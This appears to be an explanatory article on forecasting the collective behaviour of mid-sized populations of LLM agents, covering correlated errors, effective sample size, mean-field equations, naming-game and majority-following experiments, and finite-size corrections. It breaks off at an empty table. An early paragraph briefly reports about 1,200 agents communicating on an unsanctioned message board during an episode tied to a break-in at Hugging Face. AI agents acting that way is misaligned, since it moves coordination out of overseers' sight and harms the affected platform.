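# Predicting the collective behaviour of AI agents in the middle-number regime

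## What the middle-number regime is

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a large language model (LLM), that chooses its own actions, such as reading messages, calling other software, trading or writing code. Companies and researchers increasingly run agents in groups whose members react to one another, and these groups can behave in ways that are hard to guess from watching one member. For example, trading agents that each follow a sensible rule may all sell in the same minute. Collective behaviour is easiest to predict when there are only a few agents, so an analyst can follow each one, or when there are a vast number of similar agents acting independently, so the analyst can work with averages. The middle-number regime is the range between these extremes, where a population has too many members to analyse one by one, but too few, or too varied, for averages to be reliable.

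Many populations of AI agents already fall in that range. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 5 to 40 trading agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, and cite earlier work by Qian and colleagues with more than 1,000 agents. Outside the laboratory, the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during the episode that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

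### From billiard balls to forest fires

The idea is much older than language models. The mathematician Warren Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, sorted scientific problems into three classes. Problems of simplicity involve two variables, or at most three or four, and they occupied physics until about 1900. Problems of disorganized complexity involve an enormous number of variables that are individually erratic but have orderly averages. Problems of organized complexity fall between the two and involve "a sizable number of factors which are interrelated into an organic whole". One of Weaver's examples was the price of wheat.

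Weaver explained the difference with a billiard table. Classical mechanics can predict the path of one ball and, with much more effort, the paths of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls, the theory still holds but the calculations become impractical. With millions of balls on a very large table, the problem gets easier again. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but statistical mechanics can predict how many balls strike a stretch of rail each second. Life insurers rely on the same effect to predict quite accurately how many customers will die this year, without knowing which ones.

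The statistical method works only if the balls move in a disorderly way, a condition that matters a great deal for AI agents. If someone lines the balls up along one rail and sends them all off on parallel paths, they never collide with one another, and the method fails however many there are. For this reason Weaver held that the main mark of the middle region was organization rather than a moderate number of variables.

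The name "medium number" comes from the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg's *An Introduction to General Systems Thinking*, first published in 1975. Weinberg's three regions are close to Weaver's. His "law of medium numbers" is that in systems in the middle region, one should expect "large fluctuations, irregularities, and discrepancy with any theory" more or less regularly. As Cook points out in *The Law of Medium Numbers*, this is a warning rather than a mathematical theorem about averages like the law of large numbers, and it gives no population size at which the trouble starts or stops. When a reader suggested calling medium-number systems imperfect systems, Weinberg (2011) agreed, except that he placed the imperfection in our understanding of them, which means a better method can move a problem out of the middle region.

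Ecologists, including Robert O'Neill and colleagues, took up the idea in the 1980s. Wildfire is a good example. According to *Scaling and Complexity in Landscape Ecology* (2019), researchers can predict how a fire behaves over centimetres to tens of metres, where the physics of combustion governs it. They can also predict fire regimes, such as the area that burns, over regions of hundreds of square kilometres or more, where climate dominates. It is harder to predict how a fire starts and spreads across a landscape, at the scales in between. The outcome depends on which patches of fuel touch, where a river or a steep slope interrupts them, and what earlier fires left behind. There are too many patches to treat one by one, and averaging over them leaves out the gaps that stop a fire.

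### Why neither end works

The first difficulty in following every agent is the number of pairs and states to track. A population of N agents contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents have 45 pairs and 1,000 agents have 499,500. If each pair can interact, and each interaction depends on what the two agents have seen before, following 1,000 agents means tracking about half a million relationships. The number of possible states of the whole population grows even faster. If each agent holds one of two opinions, N agents have 2ᴺ possible configurations, as *Physics of Agents* (2026) notes. That is about 34 million for 25 agents and a 302-digit number for 1,000.

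This approach can still work when there are many objects. Ryan (2008) notes in *What is a Systems Approach?* that Newton needed to consider only 10 of the roughly 100,000 objects in the solar system. The Sun's mass is far greater than the rest, and the pull between two bodies does not depend on any third body, so the pull between each pair can be computed separately and the results added. Neither property holds in general for a population of language-model agents. An agent's reply to one message often depends on what a third agent wrote earlier, and influence may be spread thinly across hundreds of agents.

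Averaging fails for a different reason. If N independent agents each act with the same random spread (standard deviation), the spread of their average is smaller by a factor of √N. The average of 25 agents therefore still fluctuates by 1/√25, or 20%, of a single agent's spread, compared with 1% for 10,000 agents. If each agent chooses between two actions as if by tossing a coin, the share that picks the first action will typically miss one half by 10 percentage points among 25 agents and by half a point among 10,000. Halving the fluctuation takes four times as many agents. A 10-point fluctuation may decide the outcome if the agents react to the majority, because they can amplify an accidental majority into a real one.

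### The effective number of independent agents

All of this arithmetic assumed that the agents are independent. If they tend to err or act together, like Weaver's balls moving on parallel paths, the number of agents is misleading. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

Let each agent's action have variance σ² (the square of its spread), and let the actions of any two agents have correlation ρ, where 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The variance of the sum of all N actions contains N terms of size σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², since each pair counts twice. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

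σ²/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same expression for agents whose answers are either right or wrong, and concludes that if ρ stays above zero, the variance settles at ρσ² as N grows instead of falling to zero.

Now ask how many fully independent agents would have an average that fluctuates just as much. Independent agents have a variance of σ²/N_eff, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

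N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Bertalanič and Fortuna trace this correction to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble one another. For 1,000 agents with a correlation of only 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the effective number is 19.6. The average of this population fluctuates by 23% of a single agent's spread, compared with 3% if the agents were independent. Adding another 9,000 agents raises the effective number only to just under 20, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.001, far too small to notice in any one pair, reduces the effective number for 1,000 agents to about 500.

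### Why copies of one model move together

A correlation of 0.05 between agents' errors would be low for copies of one language model. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so a question that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models this by splitting each agent's error into a part shared by all the agents and a part of its own. Averaging the agents' answers reduces the individual parts but not the shared part. The correlation between two agents' errors is the shared part's fraction of the total variance.

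Begin and colleagues measured this by letting ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, trade on questions that each had one true and one false answer, and recording which agents were wrong on which questions. The errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The effective number, measured directly, stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 for groups of 5 to 40 agents, and by the formula it would still be about 1.4 at 1,000. The market of ten was no more accurate than one agent alone.

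Making the models' output more random reduces the correlation but does not remove it. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, which raised the effective number of ten agents only to 1.7. Part of the cause seems to be a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour preferred answers. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open Tulu 3 model from before and after that stage, and the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. They used only two-answer questions from a collection built around common misconceptions, so 0.70 may well be too high for other tasks.

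Mixing models makes agents more independent, though less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.40 across four model families, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judging the same software packages supplied about as much information as 1.6 independent judges. Models from rival companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Using better models may increase the overlap. On one leaderboard examined in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and the errors of more accurate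 models coincided more often.

Despite these figures, 1,000 copies are sometimes more predictable than one or two. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measured correlation depends on what one takes independence to look like, and this choice matters for prediction. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between separately drawn answers of one model to some questions being harder than others for every copy. On a single fixed question, those answers are independent. If a copy gets a certain question wrong 30% of the time and 1,000 copies answer it without contact, the number of wrong answers will nearly always lie between 270 and 330. An analyst who knows only the model's error rate over many questions may be off by hundreds, because almost all copies fail on some questions and almost none fail on others.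 It is therefore worth measuring a single agent in the exact situation one wants to predict.

Contact between agents can make their answers more correlated. In tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents built on one small model first solved hard word problems alone and then revised their answers. Their agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is full consensus. In general, measuring agents in isolation cannot show how much correlation their conversation will create.

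### Terms for describing a population

Heterogeneity means that agents differ in their underlying model, instructions, memory, goals or number of contacts. An agent's number of contacts is called its degree, so a coordinator that writes to everyone in a population of 200 has degree 199. In a well-mixed population, any agent is equally likely to meet any other, so there are no neighbourhoods or hubs. Few deployed systems are like this, but many calculations start by assuming a well-mixed population.

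The main one of these calculations is the mean-field approximation, in which each agent responds to the population average instead of to particular other agents. *Physics of Agents* uses a version for networks, in which each agent responds to the average opinions of its own neighbours. This replaces 2ⁿ configurations with n equations, one for each agent's average opinion. If the population is also well mixed and its members are alike, a single equation can be enough. However, the method ignores correlations between agents, which the previous pages showed are large in some cases.

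*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two assumptions for replacing individual agents with a single population average. The agents must be interchangeable, so that only the number taking each action matters, and no single agent may have much influence on the rest. A population can satisfy both assumptions in one part and neither in another. For example, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) applies the method to the many short-lived agents of the July 2026 incident but leaves out the few that coordinated them.

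A finite-size effect is any difference between a real population and the infinite one that a mean-field equation describes. One example is the random fluctuation of an average over 25 agents. Another is a population switching by chance from one convention to another when the equation predicts that it will never switch. Ying (2026) proved in *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* that, for populations of unlike agents, the mean-square error of the long-run prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of agents. The typical error therefore shrinks as 1/√M, the same slow rate as before. Unlike a proof for identical agents, this one also requires the dynamics to be robust to changes in the starting condition.

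### Four things one may want to predict

How hard prediction is depends on what one wants to know. The hardest task is to predict what each agent will do and when. Language models choose their words partly at random, and one different word early in a conversation can change the later messages, so forecasts of individual agents tend to become inaccurate quickly. In *Are There General Laws in Ecology?*, the ecologist John Lawton (1999) compares predicting animal populations to predicting weather and climate. Nobody can forecast the exact path of a chaotic population very far ahead, but one can predict the bounds within which it fluctuates.

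Predicting the distribution of group outcomes is a more modest goal of that kind. Suppose we run the same population 100 times, and all the agents end up using convention A in 70 runs and convention B in 30. A good forecast would give a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. The average outcome, 70% of agents using A, is the correct mean, but it doesn't describe any of the runs. Checking such a forecast requires many repetitions, which are easy to run in a simulation but rarely available in deployment.

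Operators often care more about where the odds change than about the odds themselves. A tipping point is the value of some condition at which a small further change moves the population to a different outcome, such as the share of stubborn agents beyond which the others give in. A model can correctly predict that a tipping point exists but be wrong about where it is. In a small population the tipping point is also less sharp, because chance makes some runs tip earlier and others later.

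The last request is to say which of two designs is safer. This can be the easiest, since only the order matters. A model that overstates the agents' conformity by the same amount in both designs may still rank them correctly, but it will fail if it omits the feature in which they differ. O'Neill (2001), in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, gives an ecological example. Two forest plots can have identical average properties but differ in stability because one is patchy and the other uniform. A model built on the averages would predict that they are equally stable.

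## Mean-field equations and the population size at which they become accurate

A mean-field calculation needs a response function, which is the measured probability that an agent takes an action given what it sees others do, and a rule for who meets whom, usually that the population is well mixed. From these, an analyst writes an equation for how the share of agents in each state changes over time, then looks for the shares at which the change stops. Two research groups have done this for language models and compared the results with simulated populations of different sizes. Larger populations behaved more predictably in one study but often failed to agree in the other, and much of this difference comes from what the agents could see.

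### The naming game

Researchers have used the naming game since the 1990s to study how a group can settle on a shared word without a leader. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version with two words. Two agents drawn at random from the population each pick a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns its partner's choice and keeps a record of its last five encounters.

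The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a wider population or tell the players to reach a general agreement. One word still usually becomes dominant. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had already reported this result with the same game.

Flint and colleagues built each population from copies of one model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 or Alibaba's QwQ-32B. All four date from 2024 or early 2025. The agents played with eleven pairs of words that carry social associations, such as "her" and "his" or "White" and "African".

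### Reading an agent's probabilities

Running this game with live models is expensive because a single run with 10,000 agents can require up to 20 million answers from the model. A run can last 1,000 rounds of 10,000 encounters each, and every encounter takes two answers. Flint and colleagues instead measured the response function once for every memory an agent could have, then simulated the game from the stored numbers.

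The number of possible memories is small enough for this. An encounter can end in four ways, because each of the two agents picks one of two words, so there are 4ʰ possible memories of h encounters. An agent that remembers between zero and five encounters therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories.

For each of these memories, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and read the scores it assigned to the two words at the point where its answer would appear. If the scores are w_A and w_B and the temperature is T, the probability of word A is

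e^(w_A/T) / [e^(w_A/T) + e^(w_B/T)]

The resulting table of 1,365 probabilities is the agent's policy. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability, without calling the model again. The method works only if the answer appears at a known position in the output, so the prompt made the models answer first and explain afterwards. If an agent reasons at length before answering, an analyst would have to sample many answers to each prompt instead.

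In an earlier version with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked the shortcut against live models. They collected 1,000 ordinary answers from Phi-4 for each of the 64 memories of three encounters. The stored and observed probabilities differed at the 5% significance level for 4 of the 64 memories, and about 3 would be expected by chance. They also ran whole populations of live agents for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results were close to the simulated ones. This second check is less precise because each point came from only 20 to 50 live runs, so the standard error could be as high as 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 7 with 50. The results for thousands of agents come from the stored policies alone.

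### The rate equation

The mean-field calculation uses the same policies but tracks only xₖ, the share of the population whose memory is in state k, rather than each individual agent.

Suppose two agents meet, and their memories make the first choose A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. Both choose A with probability 0.48, only the first does with probability 0.32, only the second with probability 0.12, and neither with probability 0.08. Each outcome moves the first agent to a different new memory, in which the latest encounter has replaced the oldest. The policy determines every Pₖ(i, j), the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j.

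In a well-mixed population, the first agent is in state i with probability xᵢ and the second in state j with probability xⱼ. Adding up all the ways of arriving in state k, and subtracting the agents that leave it, gives the rate equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

There is one such equation for each of the 1,365 states regardless of the number of agents, so a million agents take no more work than a hundred. The equations are approximate because the product xᵢxⱼ treats the two agents' memories as independent. This is wrong in a group of three, where each agent's last five encounters were all with the same two partners. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) also attribute the erratic behaviour of small groups partly to correlated memories, and find that mean-field predictions are accurate only above a characteristic group size.

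A fixed point is a set of shares that the equation leaves unchanged. Full consensus on A, where every agent remembers ten uses of A and none of B, is a fixed point if an agent with that memory is certain to choose A again. The same holds for B. Other fixed points could exist, but Flint and colleagues found mixed outcomes for only a few combinations of model and word pair when they solved the equations numerically.

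The analyst then tests whether a consensus is stable by changing a few agents' memories slightly and calculating whether the deviation shrinks or grows. Close to the fixed point, the deviation changes roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how each share responds to small changes in the others. The consensus recovers if λ is negative, but a few stray choices are enough to break it up if λ is positive. In the preprint, Flint and colleagues give eigenvalues for Llama of 0.43 for consensus on "White" and −0.45 for consensus on "African", so only the consensus on "African" is stable.

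For GPT-4o the same two values are −0.62 and −0.92. Both consensus states are stable, so stability does not determine which one a population will reach. That depends on the basins of attraction, the sets of starting conditions from which the equation leads to each consensus. All agents in the game start with empty memories, so the equation has a single starting point and follows a single path, which for GPT-4o ends at "African".

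### How interaction changed the agents' preferences

Flint and colleagues define an agent's individual bias as its preference for one word before it interacts with other agents. A population has a collective bias if interaction makes consensus on one word more likely than expected from that initial preference. The researchers compared the two biases in 1,000 simulated runs for each model and word pair, with 24 agents per population.

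In some populations, interaction amplified a preference that the agents already had. GPT-4o and Llama agents both initially favoured "Mexican" over "American", and their populations agreed on "Mexican" more often than that preference alone implied. Interaction could also create a collective bias, as when agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" mostly ended up agreeing on "African". In other cases, it reversed a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

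A population of individually neutral agents can become biased because the usual test of neutrality covers only the empty memory, while the outcome of the game also depends on the other 1,364 possible memories. An agent may have no preference at the start but, after a mismatch, switch to A more readily than to B, and this asymmetry adds up over many encounters. In the simplest theoretical version of the naming game, an agent's bias does not depend on its memory, and interaction can only amplify that bias. Phi-4 came closest to this simple theory, but even its populations diverged strongly from it on five of the eleven word pairs.

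The direction of the collective bias also varied between models, which tests of single agents would have missed. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

### Small, intermediate and large populations

The mean-field equation predicts one outcome for each model and word pair, but real runs can end in either word. How often a run differs from the prediction depends on population size. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100%, to three figures, with 1,000. The mean-field forecast of "African" would therefore be wrong in 28% of runs with 10 agents and 2% with 100.

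Flint and colleagues distinguish three ranges of population size by what drives the outcome. In a small population, the first few encounters almost entirely determine the outcome. A word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories, and the group agrees within a few rounds. Since agents make these early choices with nearly empty memories, the result mostly reflects individual bias.

In intermediate populations, an early lead is rarely large enough to decide which word the agents agree on. The word that the policies favour, which the researchers call the strong word, becomes more common on average, but chance can delay its spread for a long time or lead the agents to agree on the other word. In some runs the agents agree quickly, while in others they keep using both words for many rounds. The most common time to agreement grows with the logarithm of the population size.

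As populations grow further, agreement on the weak word takes longer to arise. Above a critical population size it stops happening, and every run that reaches agreement settles on the strong word. The critical population size is the number of agents at which the kind of collective outcome changes, in this case from one that depends on chance to one that is nearly certain. Above this size, the simulations match the mean-field equation.

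The critical size, above which the equation is safe to use, varies with the model and the task. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" were predictable with only 2 agents, while QwQ-32B populations choosing between "Black" and "White" still showed finite-size effects at about 10,000. The same model could have very different critical sizes for different word pairs, so an analyst has to find the value for the particular model and task. Corrections of order 1/N, the subject of the next section, can make the equation usable for smaller groups.

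The stability analysis explains why a few populations never settled. Large Llama populations failed to agree on "less" or "more" because both consensus states were unstable. Whenever one word came close to taking over, the other spread again. For "old" and "young", one consensus was unstable and the other marginal, with an eigenvalue so close to zero that small deviations hardly faded. With QwQ-32B, by contrast, some small populations failed to settle on "husband" or "wife" because consensus on the weak word was marginal and chance kept disturbing it. Large populations reliably reached the stable consensus on the strong word.

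Collective bias still grew with population size when Flint and colleagues changed the points, the temperature or the length of memory. It also did so when agents sent each other brief reasons for their choices, which is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to one-word messages. However, they could test fewer population sizes in this version because it cost much more to run.

### Following the majority

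In the naming game, an agent learns about the population only through its last five partners. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) instead studies agents that see everyone at once.

Each agent holds one of two opinions, named "k" and "z" so that neither has much meaning, and the group starts evenly split. At each step the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents and their opinions. The agent states which opinion it wants to support. It does not see its own current opinion, has no memory of earlier steps, and is not instructed to agree with anyone. The researchers swap the two names at random during the run to cancel out any preference for a letter.

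They tested ten models: Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The versions date from June 2023 to June 2024, so they are several generations behind the models of late 2026. In groups of 50, with about ten updates per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

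The state of the group is a single number, m, the difference between the two camps divided by the number of agents. An even split has m = 0, a split of 60 to 40 has m = 0.2, and unanimity has m = 1 or −1. The response function is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion when the group's state is m. For nearly all the models it followed one S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two camps are equal. The number β, called the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and with a very large β it always joins the majority, however slim. When the split is 60 to 40, an agent joins the majority with probability 0.55 if β = 0.5 and 0.69 if β = 2. In the preprint, the curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was slightly more likely to join the minority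 when the majority was small.

Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a simple model of a magnet, the Curie–Weiss model, in which every atom feels the average direction of all the others. This let De Marzo and colleagues borrow its solution. An updated agent counts as +1 with probability P(m) and as −1 otherwise, so its expected contribution is 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm). The group's average therefore changes at the rate tanh(βm) − m, and it stops changing at a value m* for which

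m* = tanh(βm*)

One can solve this by putting in a starting value and feeding each answer back into the formula. With β = 0.5 and a 60–40 split, the values run 0.2, 0.100, 0.050, 0.025 and on towards zero, so the group returns to an even split. With β = 2 and the same start, they run 0.2, 0.380, 0.641, 0.857, 0.937 and settle at about 0.96, which corresponds to 98% of the agents on one side. An even split is the only solution when β is below 1. Above that value it is unstable, and the group moves to one side or the other.

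### Why a large group may fail to agree

With β = 2, about 2% of agents dissent from the majority at any moment. In a group of 50 that is one agent, and a small fluctuation is enough to produce full agreement. In a group of 1,000 it is about 21 agents, who would all have to switch before anyone else defected. De Marzo and colleagues show that the average time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in practice large groups never reach it.

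The same reasoning gives the majority force β needed for quick unanimity. For large β, the dissenting share is close to e^(−2β), so N agents include about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number is about one when β = ½ ln N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by comparing the size of the random fluctuations with the distance to unanimity.

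This threshold rises with group size, while the measured β fell for most models as groups grew. The two meet at the critical population size, which the researchers call the critical group size. In the preprint it was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a university summary of the journal version, gives the same range, from about 30 to about 1,000.

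Direct simulations supported this. The time GPT-4 Turbo groups took to agree grew slowly with group size, as the theory predicts above the threshold. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o groups, it rose sharply near the critical size. The evidence for the largest groups is limited because the result for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether β falls with longer lists of opinions because the models lose count. They showed the models a string of letters and asked which letter was the most frequent. Accuracy hardly changed between 51 and 501 letters, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo did well. They concluded that the fall in β had to do with the social form of the prompt rather than with counting ability.

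*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured β again on six models and reached a different explanation. A clear majority of 75 to 25 swayed the models at any list length. The response to slim majorities weakened in longer lists, but only in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. The decline in GPT-4o disappeared when the prompt included the vote count or just asked which opinion was more common. A reasonable reading of both sets of tests is that these models can find a slim majority in a long list if the prompt draws attention to the numbers, but do so less reliably when it only asks which opinion they support.

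The decline seems to be a feature of older models. Itkin found no decline in DeepSeek's chat model or in the newer reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on nine models, reports that β stayed level or rose slightly across groups of 20 to 500 agents built on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. Critical sizes measured on models from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to those of current models.

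Even a constant β does not guarantee unanimity. Itkin takes β = 1 as the threshold and concludes that DeepSeek's model, with a steady β of about 1.9, has no critical size. That is right if "agreement" means a lasting majority. Quick unanimity has a stricter threshold of ½ log N, which a β of 1.9 meets only up to about 45 agents. In larger groups, a small and changing minority remains, which may be harmless in a vote but not where every agent must follow the same safety rule.

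### Adding a preference to the equation

Most real choices are less neutral than "k" and "z". In the follow-up, De Marzo and colleagues used 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and added a second number, h, for the model's own bias:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias works as if the agent saw a larger majority for the opinion it prefers. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks its preferred opinion about 60% of the time. The equilibrium condition becomes m* = tanh[β(m* + h)], and for a weak enough bias it has two stable solutions, one on each side. A group that starts with a large majority for the opinion its members disfavour can then stay there. Setting both the equation and its slope to the point where the second solution vanishes gives the largest bias for which this can happen:

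h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 this is about 0.27. A group whose members have a bias of 0.2 can remain stuck on the opinion they disfavour, but a group with a bias of 0.4 will return to the opinion its members prefer.

The researchers tested this prediction about groups, which was made entirely from measurements on single responses. For each model, they took 20 random opinion pairs and started ten runs per pair with 95% of the agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The calculated boundary separated the pairs for which groups kept that opinion from those for which they returned to the favoured one. More than 60% of all the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, lay on the side of the boundary where a group can get stuck. The wording of the prompt shifted both β and h somewhat, so rephrasing the question could move pairs close to the boundary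 across it.

### Why size had opposite effects

In the naming game, an agent's input contains five encounters whether there are 24 agents or 10,000, so the policy and the rate equation are the same at every population size. A larger population only reduces the noise. Because the policies usually favour one word, that word wins more often as the population grows.

In the majority game, each agent's input lists every other agent, so it grows with the group. In the older models, this growth weakened the response to slim majorities, so adding agents changed β and therefore the equation. Flint and colleagues also cite this contrast between local and global information as the reason the two studies are not comparable.

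Two other differences add to the effect, and one is how stable a consensus is. Where consensus is a fixed point in the naming game, an agent that remembers only A keeps choosing A, so complete agreement persists. In the majority game with β = 2, each updated agent has about a 2% chance of dissenting even when all the others agree, and a larger group has more chances for someone to dissent.

The studies also asked different questions. Flint and colleagues asked which word would win, while De Marzo and colleagues first asked whether the group would agree at all. With neutral letters, neither side has an advantage, so chance decides between "k" and "z" at any population size. A mean-field equation can therefore predict that 98% of the agents will end up on one side, but not which side.

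What agents see also affects the population size at which the equation becomes accurate. In the majority game, every agent responds to the population average, just as the mean-field approximation assumes. This may be why the boundary for stuck groups worked with only 50 agents. In the naming game, each agent samples a few partners, and the assumption becomes true only gradually as the population grows. Itkin makes the same distinction for simulated societies in general: if all agents react to one shared figure, such as an inflation rate, replacing them with an average agent causes an error that shrinks as 1/√N, but the error can persist if they react to their own neighbourhoods.

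Before running any simulation, an operator could first check whether an agent's input changes as the population grows. If it does not, one measured policy can serve for all sizes. If it does, as when agents read a shared feed, a full message history or a list of votes, the operator has to measure the response function again at the planned deployment size.

### Mixed models, networks and open-ended actions

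Each population in both studies consisted of copies of a single model. A rate equation for two models is easy to write, with a separate set of 1,365 memory states for each, but neither study tested one. The results for "her" and "his" suggest that mixed populations could be hard to predict, since populations of only QwQ-32B and populations of only GPT-4o move in opposite directions. The outcome might depend on the exact proportions of the two models.

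Both studies also assumed well-mixed populations. If agents exchange messages with a fixed set of partners, their memories overlap, and the product xᵢxⱼ is no longer a good estimate of who meets whom. A later section covers the different calculations needed for the same policies on networks.

The restriction to two options may be the hardest to remove. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a report on the journal version, quotes De Marzo describing the set-up as "deliberately minimal", with no memory, no stakes and no correct answer. De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier, but adds that following a majority involves no division of labour and no reasoning about what others intend. The naming game includes memory and rewards, but its method depends on listing every memory an agent could have. With ten words instead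 of two, an encounter can end in 100 ways, so five remembered encounters give about 10 billion possible memories. No such list exists for agents that write free text, call software or edit files, so an analyst must first decide which few features of their behaviour to count.

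## Corrections for small and mixed populations

A mean-field equation gives the same answer for 20 agents as for 20 million. Part of its error in small populations is systematic, so an analyst can calculate and subtract that part. Researchers in computer networking and biochemistry developed these corrections, and the networking researchers have tested them on populations of 10 to 50 members.

### Where the error comes from

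Suppose the share X of agents taking an action fluctuates around an average μ, and the population responds to it according to a function f. A mean-field calculation uses f(μ), the response to the average share, while the real population produces the average of f(X). The two are equal if f is a straight line, because the extra response when X is high cancels the missing response when X is low. If f is curved, they differ by an amount that depends on how sharply it bends, given by its second derivative f″, and on how much X varies:

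average of f(X) ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ) Var(X)

For example, let f(X) = X² and let the share X be 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The response to the average share, 0.5, is 0.25, but the average response is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. The formula gives the same difference, ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01.

If the agents depend on one another only weakly, the variance shrinks as 1/N, and so does this error. The correction improves a forecast of the average over many runs but does not make any one run more predictable.

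### A worked example with 20 agents

Suppose agents copy an action from one another, such as a workaround for a broken tool. Each active agent contacts others at random at rate 2, and an inactive agent that it contacts becomes active. Each active agent drops the action at rate 1. If x is the active share, the mean-field equation is

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x) − x = x − 2x²

A population that starts with some active agents settles at x = 0.5, or 10 agents out of 20. The correction needs three numbers at that point:

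- The slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 4x = −1, so small deviations die away at rate 1.
- Its second derivative is −4.
- Agents start the action at a total rate of 0.5N and drop it at the same rate, which makes N events per unit of time. Each event moves the share by 1/N, so together they add variance at the rate N × (1/N)² = 1/N.

The pull back towards 0.5 removes variance at twice the rate at which deviations decay. This balances the variance added by random fluctuations when 2Var(X) = 1/N, so the variance is 1/(2N). For 20 agents, the variance is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.16.

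Once the population has settled, its average rate of change is zero. If the true average share is 0.5 + d, the slope contributes −d to this rate and the curvature contributes ½ × (−4) × 1/(2N) = −1/N. Setting the sum to zero gives d = −1/N, so the corrected share is 0.5 − 1/N. For 20 agents, this is 0.45, or nine active agents instead of ten.

This example is small enough to check exactly, because 20 agents have only 21 possible counts of active members. Solving the equations for the probability of each count gives an average active share of 0.443 while the action survives. The correction removes almost 90% of the mean-field error.

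| Agents | Mean-field share | Corrected share | Exact share while the action survives | Average time until the action dies out, starting from half active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
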